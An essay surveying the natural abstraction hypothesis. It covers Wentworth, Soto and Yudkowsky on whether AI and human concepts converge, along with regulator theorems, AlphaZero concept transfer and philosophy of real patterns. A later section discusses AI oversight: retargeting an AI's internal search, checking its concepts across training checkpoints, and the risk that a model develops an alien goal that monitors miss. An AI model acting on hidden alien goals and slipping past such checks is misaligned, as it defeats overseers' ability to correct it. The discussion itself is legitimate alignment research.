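Describing a tree's wood and seeds explains most of what makes it a weed tree, but people also have to mention gutters and pavements. The more a concept depends on facts about its users, the more likely an observer with other interests is to lack it. For this reason, the commenter who wrote to Wentworth about compression expected other observers to be fairly likely to share the concept "tree" and much less likely to share "justice". Some parts of justice might be natural for any beings who have to cooperate, but others probably depend on human social instincts, which are complicated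 and have a long evolutionary history that could have gone differently.

"Kosher" is an even clearer case, because it is a poor abstraction of meat but a good abstraction of people's behaviour. Some of its criteria are anatomical. Land animals must chew the cud and have split hooves, and fish must have fins and scales. But an observer interested only in animals would have no reason to group salmon with cows and leave out pigs and prawns. Even two identical steaks can differ in whether they are kosher, depending on how a butcher slaughtered the cows. Yet an observer who wants to predict what a particular family will buy for dinner may find the concept indispensable.

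AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a related distinction in a 2024 exchange with Wentworth. He expects an AI's concepts to noticeably resemble human ones where they serve only to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised if it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and least on what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the mind that uses them.

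Yudkowsky's example is the concept "easy to understand", which depends on who is trying to understand. Multiplying two 20-digit numbers is easy for a computer and hard for a person, while following a joke might be the reverse. He suggests that an AI might sort problems by which of several methods would solve them and have no general concept of ease. He thinks the same difficulty affects human values and corrigibility, the willingness of an AI to let people correct it or shut it down. If he is right, an AI is especially unlikely to have some of the concepts that people most want it to share.

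One commenter objected that a reflective concept can be restated as facts about the person who uses it. "Easy to understand" then becomes "easy for humans to understand". An outsider could learn this by observing which explanations people follow and which confuse them. Another argued that an AI that had to predict human behaviour would probably represent human values explicitly, because modelling people as pursuing goals is efficient. Even a mistaken idea of what people want could be useful to it, since people act on their ideas about themselves.

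Wentworth replied about a year and a half later, accepting much of Yudkowsky's description but drawing a less pessimistic conclusion. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking as a person does, but he thought it might still have the human concept as part of its model of people. Researchers could perhaps use that concept, provided they did not assume the AI cared about it. He also doubted that corrigibility is a reflective concept, because it may be possible to describe what a corrigible system does without referring to how the system sees itself.

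Player A could be in the same situation on a shared board. It might have a perfect concept of the rim and use it only to predict where player B will undo its work.

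## Whether a general intelligence can acquire any observer's abstractions

Player A needs the concept of a rim only because player B is on the board. Wentworth's main reply to the critics applies even when there are no other players. In the conversation with Soto, he argues that an observer with certain goals benefits from tracking many abstractions, including ones it has no use for yet.

Wentworth's example is a board game or video game in which the players don't learn the winning condition until late in the game. Before then, they can still accumulate resources, gather information and build general-purpose tools, which will probably help whatever the winning condition turns out to be. Such a player should track a lot of abstractions and be able to learn new ones quickly when the goal becomes clear. Wentworth calls this general intelligence and thinks people have it. The world is too big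 for anyone to track every natural abstraction, but he thinks there are basically none that people couldn't learn if they needed to.

Soto asked about an AI that comes to care about "molecular squiggles", patterns of molecules that mean nothing to people. Wentworth answered that he could probably understand such a pattern once he paid attention to it. He expects any dangerous AI to have the same ability, and to already track most general properties of human beings because those properties are relevant to so much else.

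This argument's claim about what an observer must track has some mathematical support, but its claim about picking up other abstractions later depends more on experience.

### When the goal comes late

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that acts to keep a system in some desired condition, as a thermostat does. The result they proved is weaker than the title. They showed only that the best regulator, if it has no needless randomness, always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would also meet this condition.

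Wentworth's replacement, which he calls the gooder regulator theorem, appears in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. It is about an observer that receives information in two batches:

1. The observer sees some data, X, about a system whose state is S.
2. It stores part of what it has learned in a memory, M, and loses the rest.
3. It receives more data, Y, which determines the game it has to play.
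4. It chooses an action using only M and Y.

Storage uses resources, so M should be as small as possible without making the observer play any worse. The theorem implies that if the possible games are varied enough, M must contain the probability of each state of the system given the first batch of data, P(S | X), and nothing else.

Suppose someone reads a barometer in the morning and can keep only a short note. If the only decision in the afternoon is whether to take an umbrella, the note can just be "yes" or "no". But if a stranger will offer a ticket in the afternoon that pays £1 if it rains, at a price nobody knows in advance, the note has to include the exact chance of rain. Someone who wrote "likely" for both 60 and 70 percent would make the wrong choice in one of those cases if the price was 65p. But if two barometer readings imply the same chance of rain, the difference between them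 doesn't matter at any price, so the note shouldn't include which one it was.

"Varied enough" means just this. For any two readings that imply different probabilities, at least one possible game must call for different play.

The theorem explains why an observer that learns its goal late needs to know a lot, but someone still has to decide what the system is. In the example, the system is only whether it rains, so a person whose afternoon bets might be about the wind would need a different note. The theorem also doesn't specify how the memory encodes the probabilities, so two observers could store the same information without either recognising the other's encoding.

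### Recovering a model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result about agents that pursue goals over many steps. In its setting, the world has a fixed list of states, such as the rooms a robot can be in, and the agent always knows the current state. The agent can get from any state to any other, though its actions may fail. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal can also be a choice between several such sequences.

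The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Richens and colleagues showed that anyone who can give such an agent goals and observe its actions can work out P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30 percent of the time. A researcher picks a number r and tells the robot to push the door ten times. The robot wins if it first raises its left arm and the door then opens at most r times, or if it first raises its right arm and the door then opens more than r times. A perfect robot raises its right arm when r is 0, 1 or 2, and its left arm when r is 3 or more. The researcher can infer from the switch at 3 that the door opens about three times in ten.

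For imperfect agents, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the robot is always at least 90 percent as successful as the best possible robot and can manage goals with 101 sub-goals, the estimate for the door is within 7 percentage points of the true probability. With 10,001 sub-goals, it is within 0.7 points. This guarantee does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate results, because it can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

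Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

This is good evidence for Wentworth's claim that broad, long-term competence requires knowledge of how the world works, but much weaker evidence about concepts. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes, people use the term "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and video generators. Here it means a table of probabilities over a list of states that the researchers supplied and also used to describe the agent's goals. Richens and colleagues say they set out to recover how the environment really behaves, not the agent's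 subjective model of it. Researchers could infer from a robot's behaviour that a door opens 30 percent of the time, even though the robot may have no concept of a door.

The table also grows quickly with the number of states. A world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 probabilities to recover. Harwood's pixel game has about 2.5 trillion states, so nobody could recover its table one entry at a time.

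Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't fully observe the state of the world. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states. An agent that chooses well between goals must therefore have the right probabilities, although it may achieve a goal without ever knowing that it did. But Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent can perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

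The theorem guarantees that an agent knows about whatever its goals concern, so what it must know still depends on its interests, through the choice of goals. For example, a robot with a black-and-white camera has to know how often green balls burst if its goals involve green balls, but not if they involve only what appears in its pictures.

### Many goals on one board

A small example of the gooder regulator theorem shows how a wide range of possible goals affects an observer's abstractions. A player sees which square of a 6-by-6 board the cursor is on and stores a note. The player learns the scoring rule only afterwards, and then has to name the colour that the square should be.

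If either player's rule might apply, the note must record which half of the board the square is in and whether it is on the rim. This takes 1.99 of the 5.17 bits that specify its position. A third possible rule, with black on the left and white on the right, would bring the total to 2.99 bits.

A player who must be ready for any colouring has to remember the exact square, because for any two squares, half of all colourings give them different colours. The same is true with far fewer than the full 69 billion colourings. Six well-chosen ones are enough to tell all 36 squares apart, and 15 picked at random have about a 98 percent chance of doing so.

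Two players with very broad goals would therefore agree, but only because neither could discard any information. Broader goals add distinctions, which gives no reason to expect general observers to settle on the small set of shared summaries that the natural abstraction hypothesis requires. Soto made a similar point to a commenter who thought that good abstractions might be those that help predict unusually many other things. Soto answered that, for any way of grouping microstates, one can always construct just as many other groupings that it helps predict.

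Something else has to narrow the choice, and in Wentworth's theory that is noise, which spreads from each thing to its neighbours. To add noise to the board, suppose that after the player writes the note, the cursor moves at random, one square up, down, left or right at each step, staying put if the edge is in the way. The player has to colour the square where it ends up. The table shows how much knowing which half the cursor started in reveals about which half it ends up in, and how much knowing whether it started on the rim reveals about whether it ends up there.

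| Steps of drift | Top or bottom half (bits) | Rim or middle (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

After ten steps, player B's division is useless, even to player B, while player A's still gives some help. This is because the cursor soon wanders off the rim, which is only one square wide, but takes longer to leave half of the board. The difference has nothing to do with the players' interests.

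This supports Wentworth's view that the world makes some summaries last longer than others, regardless of what anyone wants. It gives less support to discreteness, because a cut from left to right lasts exactly as long as one from top to bottom, and a slanted cut through the centre would last about as long as either. Wentworth could say that all these cuts are crude versions of one abstraction, the cursor's rough location. That seems right, but how much detail is worth keeping depends on how far ahead the observer is looking, as with the two bits that flip at different rates.

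### Decoding another mind's concepts

Even if the same abstractions are available to everyone, people might struggle to understand an AI that uses ones they have never needed. A commenter on Soto's post argued that Wentworth had treated two different abilities as one. A general intelligence may be able to notice any regularity in the world and form a concept of it, but that doesn't mean it can work out what a concept in someone else's mind implies about the world.

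An observer's concepts can be hard to acquire because they rest on other concepts. Someone who had never used money could study financial records for years and notice that recessions often follow when long-term interest rates fall below short-term ones. But if this person looked into an economist's mind and found the concept "inverted yield curve", they would not understand it without the concepts of a bond, a loan and interest, which all depend on money. If every unfamiliar concept rested on three more, and this went on for five levels, they would have to learn 363 other concepts first. The commenter thought this might not be feasible for a mind with limited time and memory, even if all the concepts involved were natural.

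The commenter also thought the box of gas was too easy an example. It has only one good set of abstractions, with no intermediate levels, so nearly any goal leads to that set. Most real situations have a huge number of valid abstractions at many levels of detail, and a limited mind learns only the few that its goals require. Someone looking for an AI's concept in the world would have to search among them all without knowing the AI's goal.

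This is a strong objection to the idea that paying attention is enough, but a weaker one to the claim that people could eventually learn another observer's abstractions. Biologists decoded the honeybees' dance without sharing any of the bees' goals, because they could watch where the bees flew afterwards. Researchers can similarly watch which inputs activate part of a neural network and what the network does next.

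A more extreme case from cryptography is the one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to undo. The usual example is multiplying two large prime numbers. Most people can work out 83 × 97 on paper in a minute, but finding the two primes that multiply to make 8,051 takes much longer, and the gap becomes enormous as the numbers get larger.

Suppose Alice thinks in terms of two very large primes and Bob in terms of their product. The product determines the primes (apart from their order), so Bob's concept leaves no uncertainty about Alice's. In the notation of the translation theorem, H(Λᴬ | Λᴮ) = 0. Yet Bob may never be able to translate his concept into Alice's, because he would have to factor the product. The mathematics of natural latents measures information but not the computation needed to extract it.

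An AI's ordinary concepts are probably not this hard to read. The network has to use them, so it must contain a reasonably quick calculation that leads from each concept to an action, and researchers can run that calculation too. Running it backwards, to find every situation in which a concept would apply, could be much harder. The example shows that no theorem about information alone can guarantee that people will be able to read an AI's concepts, though it doesn't show that they will be unreadable.

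### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Chess offers a direct test of whether people can acquire a machine's concepts. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's internal representations and human chess concepts.

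Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. Their method had four main steps:

1. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that it considered and rejected. They then searched for a direction in its internal activity that consistently separated the two, and treated this direction as a candidate concept.
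2. They found other positions in which the same direction explained AlphaZero's choice.
3. They used some of these positions to train an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves, and kept the concept only if this helped with positions that the earlier version had not seen.
4. They discarded concepts that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

The third step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1 percent of the rest. This doesn't mean that people could never learn the discarded ones, because Schut and colleagues expected many candidates to be familiar ideas or to apply to only a single position.

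Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They next studied AlphaZero's solutions, with no names or explanations for the concepts, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
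| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, their scores rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further to tempt the opponent into attacking it with a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence around the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. Strong players know each of these ideas. The grandmaster who saw this concept improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, and called a related plan useful but "not natural".

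The experiment is encouraging for Wentworth because, after seeing only a few examples, people got better at using concepts that a machine had found for itself. But the sample was tiny, and no comparison group of grandmasters studied other positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have improved partly because they learned to expect strange moves. The researchers also had trouble describing the concepts and warned that their descriptions might be incomplete, so the grandmasters seem to have got better at applying concepts that no one could yet fully explain.

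The result also fits the commenter's picture of a tower. World champions already have nearly all the lower levels, and a beginner shown the same solutions would presumably have learned very little. AlphaZero and its students also shared the same board, rules and aim of winning, so the experiment did not test whether people can learn the concepts of a system with a different goal.

Schut and colleagues found that in one of the later layers of AlphaZero's network, positions from its own games varied along 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from human games. They treat this number as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. By that measure, AlphaZero's games had about 5 percent more concepts, which suggests how much was new. But both counts rely on AlphaZero's own representations, so they would miss any human idea that AlphaZero lacked.

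### Reading an AI's concepts and changing its goals

Soto raised this because of a plan Wentworth has for making AI safe. If a capable AI contains a general process that searches for ways to reach a goal, researchers might find that process and give it a different goal. Wentworth calls this retargeting the search. It works only if the AI has an internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue and the researchers can find that concept.

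The plan doesn't require people to understand everything the AI thinks about. An AI with squiggle concepts might still have a good concept of human wishes, as Wentworth expects. But the commenter who described the tower doubted this would be enough. To replace the old goal safely, researchers probably have to identify it first, or they won't know what to overwrite and what else they might break. That could be difficult because the old goal may have no short description in human terms.

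Richens and colleagues suggest that extracting world models from capable agents could make the agents safer, since people could use the models to check the agents' plans. These models would become more accurate as the agents got better at long tasks, which is also when the checks would matter most. But researchers can recover a model only over the states they think to list, so even a perfectly accurate model would omit the squiggles if the list did.

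Soto suggested that by the time people look inside a trained AI, it might already have a goal about squiggles, and some of its abstractions might have changed to track them. Researchers could instead check its concepts throughout training, though this might take "a trillion checks" if abstractions depended strongly enough on goals. Soto's intuition was that it wouldn't take that many, but he wanted a more quantitative argument.

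The answer depends partly on whether abstractions change in jumps. Suppose developers save a copy of the network at each of a million steps, and a concept changes abruptly once and stays changed. They can find the change in about 20 checks by comparing the first copy with the middle one, then repeatedly halving the stretch that must contain it. If the concept instead drifts slightly all the time, there is no single change to find, and they must check often enough to recognise the concept from one check to the next. Abrupt changes would therefore make an AI easier to monitor as well as to understand. But 20 checks are enough only if the developers already know which concept to follow, and they could easily miss a new concept with no human counterpart.

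Soto also mentioned the more hopeful possibility that an AI whose concepts came from ordinary tasks on Earth would find it hard to form a very alien goal. If it did form one, it might lack the concepts to pursue it well, and further training might then remove the goal.

That hope depends on what the AI learns from. If Stakenborg is right that current models have recognisable concepts because they learn from human data, it would no longer be justified once developers trained them differently. AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, since it developed many human chess concepts without any human games. But it was playing a game that people invented, with the same aim as human players. An AI that learned mainly from its own experiments on molecules would have much less in common with the people trying to read it.

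## Whether an abstraction can depend on observers and still be objective

Even if people could learn every abstraction that an AI or an alien uses, there might be no fact about which abstractions are natural. Soto's most radical argument, in a post that followed the conversation with Wentworth, points towards that conclusion. Soto starts by asking why learning works. A model trained on part of a dataset can often predict the rest because both parts have the same regularities. The basic laws of physics partly explain these regularities, because the laws are simple and, under them, things directly affect only their neighbours. Soto suggests that if the laws were different in these respects, nobody would exist to ask the question, because people are themselves large, regular patterns.

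It is hard to say what makes a pattern a good one. Pressure is useful for predicting whether a person can survive in a room. But "a living person" is also a macrostate, since an enormous number of arrangements of atoms count as a living person. So pressure is a good way to group microstates only for someone who already cares about another grouping, such as living people. Soto argues that the microstates alone give no reason to pick out either grouping, which makes the usual defence of pressure circular.

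Soto also explains why people don't notice the circle. Pressure is easy for people to track and can kill them because the state of a human body shares a lot of information with the pressure around it. The exact position of one electron is hard to track and almost never affects whether someone lives or dies. The world therefore seems regular to people partly because they notice, and depend on, groupings that resemble their own. An observer built from very different groupings might find many patterns in a universe that looks random to us. Soto compares this to dust theory, the idea that even a random cloud of dust contains minds if it is interpreted in the right way.

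### A clock in a jumbled universe

Soto is right that a random-looking universe can contain patterns for an observer who groups its states correctly. Suppose a universe has 16 possible microstates, and its only law is a list of which one follows which. State 3 leads to 11, 11 leads to 6, and so on in no apparent order, until the universe has been through all 16 and returns to 3. Anyone who watched for less than a full cycle would see no pattern. But an observer who called every other state in the sequence a tick, and the rest tocks, would see ticks and tocks alternate perfectly, as in a clock.

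Some groupings are still better than others. Of the 6,435 ways to divide 16 states into two groups of eight, the clock is the only one in which the current group always determines the next. This is true whatever the observer cares about, because each grouping is tested only on how well it predicts its own future, a test similar to the one behind Shalizi and Moore's macrostates. So the argument shows that a grouping is useful only relative to a target, but that target can be the grouping's own future.

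Soto could answer that being able to predict a grouping's future from its present state is just one more thing we might want from it. But observers have little choice about wanting this, because they have to remember things, and a memory is a part of the observer whose later state depends reliably on its earlier one. Something made only of groupings whose present state gave no information about their future could not be an observer.

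Another of Soto's examples shows only that we might fail to recognise a universe just like ours. Someone could take a complete record of our universe and shuffle all the positions in space. A reader would then find no molecules and might not even notice that things affect their neighbours, though the right unshuffling would restore everything. But the people in the record would still have pressure gauges, because shuffling the record doesn't affect them.

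A counterexample to natural abstractions would be two observers in the same universe, under the same laws, built from groupings that have nothing in common. Soto raises this possibility but doesn't describe such a pair. The two would have trouble noticing each other because, by Soto's reasoning, things affect us in ways we can track to the extent that they share information with us. An AI that runs on chips people built and answers their questions is less foreign to us than that.

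### Does the world limit the maps?

A commenter on the conversation with Wentworth agreed that people's maps of the world depend on their senses, but thought it wrong to conclude that the world allows any map. The commenter took an example of a bad abstraction from Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991). The centre of population of the United States is the point with as many inhabitants to the north as to the south, and as many to the east as to the west. It is well defined, but little else depends on it. The commenter thought that good abstractions pick out the parts of the world with unusually wide effects, and that almost any mind trying to model the world would therefore arrive at the concept of pressure.

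Soto replied that the world does shape maps, but that a separate argument is needed to show it shapes them all in the same way, because two kinds of map that don't translate into each other could both work well in the same world. Soto also thought that appealing to "wide effects" made the argument circular again, since someone has to decide which effects count. Counting them won't help if, as Soto maintains, every grouping helps to predict the same number of others.

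Soto's claim about counting is right in the toy universe. Any two ways of dividing the states into two groups of eight differ only by a relabelling of the states, so each division overlaps with the rest in the same way. But the count leaves out the law that determines which state follows which, and that law makes one division a clock. Soto is right to ask for an argument that maps will converge, but the counting argument gives no reason to think they won't.

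### Patterns that nobody has to notice

The philosopher of mind Dennett wanted to defend the reality of beliefs without locating each one in the brain. He began with a simpler case, a picture made of ten rows of 90 dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but a short instruction would reproduce it just as well.

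If random errors change some of the dots, the sender also has to list the exceptions. With 10 percent of the dots wrong, the list takes at least about 420 bits, and with 25 percent wrong, about 730. With half wrong, it takes all 900, so describing the bars saves nothing. According to Dennett, a pattern is real if the data have some description shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that people miss, and those patterns would have been there all along.

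By Dennett's test, observers determine which patterns they notice in a set of data, but not which patterns it contains. If a gauge on a sealed tank gives the same reading a thousand times, one number can replace the whole list. An alien that had never thought of pressure would be missing a shorter description of those readings, whatever its interests. But knowing the pressure would barely shorten a list of every molecule's position and velocity, because nearly all of that list describes details that the pressure doesn't determine. The test gives a definite answer once someone has supplied the data, so the observer's senses and instruments still matter just as much, because they determine what data there is to test.

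Dennett also doesn't expect one best pattern. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects to be wrong fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong less often but does more work for each bet. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no need to say that one of them has the real pattern. He credits a similar example from nature to the philosopher William Wimsatt. An insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over a patch of ground with ants in it.

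Wentworth could accept Dennett's anteater example, since "ant" and "density of ants" might both belong to the set of natural abstractions. Another of Dennett's cases is harder for Wentworth to accept. Two people might explain a woman's behaviour by attributing somewhat different beliefs to her. Both explanations predict her behaviour well over the years, but their predictions differ for some crucial decisions, and neither is right more often. Dennett thinks there could be two equally real patterns, with no deeper fact to settle which beliefs she has. If so, abstractions of minds may be less determinate than abstractions of gases.

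If a real pattern can fit the data with some noise left over, it is hard to say how much noise is too much. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that if any pattern is real, they all are, because any set of data is the sum of any pattern we like and a remainder. Oceanographers, for example, find several patterns in the height of the sea. The Earth's rotation makes it bulge at the equator, uneven gravity makes it about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, and tides and currents add much smaller differences. A different part of the data counts as noise for each pattern. Scientists can also find evidence in what others treated as noise. Astronomers used to ignore the marks that ozone in the atmosphere leaves on starlight, until R. Elizabeth Griffin used them to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century. McAllister concludes that no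 level of noise separates real patterns from unreal ones.

This is a convincing argument that there is no sharp line, but it doesn't make all patterns equal. Suppose someone tosses a coin 900 times and calls the result a pattern in Dennett's picture. Listing the dots that differ from it would take as many bits as sending the picture itself. McAllister could still call this pattern real, but a natural abstraction has to be a summary that helps, and the observer doesn't decide how much it helps.

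A pattern can also be hard to find in a physical system even when its description is short. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse, whose work the Santa Fe Institute has described, proposes that a pattern is, roughly, more real if a short set of instructions is enough to read it off the physical system. An ordinary clock meets this test because we only need to look at its hands. In the toy universe, saying which states are ticks takes about 13 bits. But a jumbled universe with 300 on-off switches has about 10⁹⁰ states, and a list of the ticks could have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

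Soto could reply that "short" depends on the language of the instructions, and that a creature made of ticks would need only very short instructions. This reply has some force, and I know of no test of simplicity that entirely avoids this problem.

​ But the language has to suit a creature that can exist under the universe's laws, which rules out most of the alternatives.

### Things that exist at one scale

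In 2007 the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross turned Dennett's idea into a general account of what science describes. Their definition, which McAllister quotes and criticises, has two main conditions. The first is that a real pattern must support predictions about new cases. For example, all the cows a farmer has seen have four legs and lived after 1900, but only the number of legs is a good guide to cows in other centuries. The second is that no simpler pattern supports the same predictions. No actual observer has to make the predictions, as long as they are possible "from a perspective that physics tells us could be physically occupied". Whether a pattern is real therefore depends on which perspectives an observer could occupy, but not on which observers exist.

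Ladyman and Ross hold that what exists is relative to scale. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman points out that a few particles in a huge volume are not an ideal gas. Yet the best laboratory vacuum contains more atoms per cubic centimetre than some of the gas astronomers study. An alien the size of a solar system might measure the pressure of a nebula as routinely as people measure tyre pressure, while an astronaut inside the nebula would find only a vacuum. Both would be right, and each could work out why the other's description was useful.

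Purposes still have a limited role in this account. Ladyman quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a body a particle if the distances between its parts don't matter "for the purposes of our investigation". By that standard, a planet is a particle in some investigations. But whether the simplification works depends on the world, and classical mechanics won't describe an electron correctly whatever the investigator's purpose. Ladyman also thinks the theories that apply at different scales fit together better than Stakenborg's patchwork suggests. For example, ray optics works when the wavelength of light is small compared with the objects in its path, so an observer can learn where its own concepts will stop working.

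Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, asks what the word "real" adds. If a pattern is real because it is useful, its reality seems to depend on its users, and two philosophers with different standards of usefulness would have no way to settle their disagreement. Wallace separates the mathematics from the words used to describe it. For simple cases such as thin gases, physicists have derived the equations for a fluid from the equations for its atoms. It is therefore a mathematical fact about the atoms that the fluid's density, temperature and flow roughly predict their own later values, and this fact does not depend on whether anyone finds the description convenient.

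The choice of which properties to treat as basic when describing the fluid is partly a matter of convenience. One person might start with density and calculate mass from it, while another does the reverse, but all their predictions agree. Similarly, an alien might have no word for pressure and use some combination of density and temperature instead. But if its theory left out the information about pressure altogether, it would make worse predictions about fluids.

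This is a good way to explain how pressure can depend on observers and still be objective, but it helps less with trees. Wallace acknowledges that sciences outside physics rely much more on ordinary language, and nobody has derived the concept of an oak from equations about atoms.

### Many correct ways to classify a tree

The philosopher John Dupré developed promiscuous realism for cases like the oak. He holds that many ways of classifying living things are equally real because they follow genuine similarities, and that scientific classification is no more natural than the others.

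The cedar of Lebanon belongs to the pine family and the western red cedar to the cypress family, so a botanist who studies how trees evolved will classify them separately. A carpenter who wants fragrant wood that resists rot has good reason to group them together. On Dupré's view, neither is making a mistake. An alien that saw ultraviolet light might group trees by how their bark reflects it, and its groups would be as real as ours if the bark did differ in that way. We should not expect the alien to have our list of species, but we could learn its groups by using an ultraviolet camera.

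Wallace thinks that philosophers who stress the disunity of science, among whom he counts Dupré, overstate their case. Biologists rely on physics constantly, and the derivation of fluids from atoms makes it hard to believe the two descriptions are unconnected. Ladyman adds that scientists usually accept something as real when several independent kinds of evidence point to it. This is a reason to rank the botanist's category above the carpenter's, even if both are real. Knowing a tree's species helps predict its leaves, seeds, wood and DNA, while knowing that a carpenter would call it cedar mostly helps predict its wood. Wentworth's redundancy condition favours the species for much the same reason.

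Franklin-Hall, in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, defines natural kinds as the categories that best serve a wide range of agents, not only people with their peculiar aims and abilities. Pressure should qualify, because divers, engineers and weather forecasters all need it, and so would any alien that stored gas in a tank. A tree species has a good chance of qualifying, since it helps people who want timber as well as people who want nuts. "Weed tree" probably fails, because few agents would use the category unless they had gutters and pavements to maintain.

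Franklin-Hall's account of natural kinds is very close to Wentworth's definition of a natural abstraction, but it reverses the explanation. Wentworth thinks that many minds use the concept of pressure because the world makes it a good summary. Franklin-Hall thinks that a category is natural because it serves many kinds of agent. Franklin-Hall accepts that this makes the principle behind natural kinds ultimately subjective. But the kinds still seem objective to any one agent, because they would stay the same if that agent's aims changed.

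The two accounts would disagree if many agents shared a category for reasons that had little to do with the world. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, raise a problem of this kind for another theory, on which a concept is natural if it covers a compact region in a mind's map of similarities. They object that this theory can't distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones such as unicorns, which resemble one another as closely as horses do. They conclude that the world itself must help determine which concepts are natural. Franklin-Hall's account partly avoids this problem because it requires a category to serve its users, and the category of unicorns wouldn't help a hunter find food.

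### Averaging over observers

Soto briefly suggests another way to remove the dependence on any one observer. A natural abstraction could be a property that is, on average, a good summary for most observers and goals. Soto expects that choosing the right average would be tricky, and notes that the definition would be of little use if observers had very different abstractions.

Harwood's pixel board shows why the choice is tricky. Suppose we treat every possible colouring of the 36 squares as a goal and weight them all equally. Every division of the board into two groups of 18 then has the same average value, because we can turn any such division into any other by swapping squares, and the swaps leave the full set of goals unchanged. Equal weighting therefore gives us no reason to prefer one of these divisions over another.

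If we count only Harwood's two kinds of player, and each has room for about one bit, the best summary on average is whichever suits the majority. Nothing about the board determines how many players of each kind to include.

The tie disappears if the cursor again drifts for ten steps before the player has to act. Even with every colouring weighted equally, knowing which half the cursor started in then helps the player much more, on average, than knowing whether it started on one of 18 squares scattered at random. This is the best case for Soto's suggestion, because the preference for halves comes from how the cursor moves, not from any player. But someone still has to choose ten steps rather than one or a thousand.

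One could also weight observers by how likely they are to evolve or be built. That would at least give the average a factual basis, but nobody knows those probabilities, and every observer studied so far comes from one planet. Franklin-Hall's definition requires a similar choice about which agents to include.

### Records that many observers can read

The physicist Wojciech Zurek and his collaborators developed a different account of objectivity, called quantum Darwinism, in which the objectivity of a fact depends on how many copies of it the world contains. They developed it to explain why everyday objects have definite properties that everyone agrees on, although quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in a combination of two places.

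People rarely examine an object directly. They usually catch some of the light that has bounced off it:

1. Light hits a speck of dust, and the path of each photon afterwards depends slightly on where the speck is.
2. The photons fly off in all directions, each carrying a partial record of the speck's position.
3. Different observers catch different photons, so they can all find out where the speck is without disturbing it or one another.

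Suppose a speck is on either the left or the right, and each photon that bounces off it indicates the correct side 60 percent of the time. Someone who catches about 130 photons and goes with the majority will be right 99 percent of the time. A million photons are enough for about 7,700 observers to check the speck's position independently. Zurek calls a property objective when its surroundings contain many copies of the information needed to determine it.

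Quantum mechanics also limits which properties can have many copies. If one photon holds a perfect record of whether the speck is on the left or the right, nobody who lacks that photon can learn anything about the phase, which describes how the two possibilities combine. Position and phase therefore can't both be widely available. The speck's interaction with light, not the observer's choice, determines which of them spreads. This constraint is stronger than any in the philosophical accounts because it rules out some alternatives altogether.

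The speck's position closely resembles a natural latent. Each batch of 130 photons is enough to work out the position, which satisfies the redundancy condition. If the errors in different photons are unrelated, the batches are also independent once the position is known, which satisfies the mediation condition. As with the box of gas, the result depends on how someone divides the surroundings into parts, since a single photon gives little information about the position.

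By this standard, the pressure in a tank is objective, because gauges at different points on the wall give nearly the same reading. The shape and position of a tree are objective too, because an alien that saw only infrared light could work them out from photons that no human eye detects. But a botanist and a carpenter can use the same light from a forest to answer different questions. The shared evidence explains why observers who ask the same question get the same answer, but not why they would ask the same question. Thousands of copies of the census record where Americans live, so a visiting alien could calculate the centre of population and agree with everyone else about where it is, yet it might have no use for that fact.
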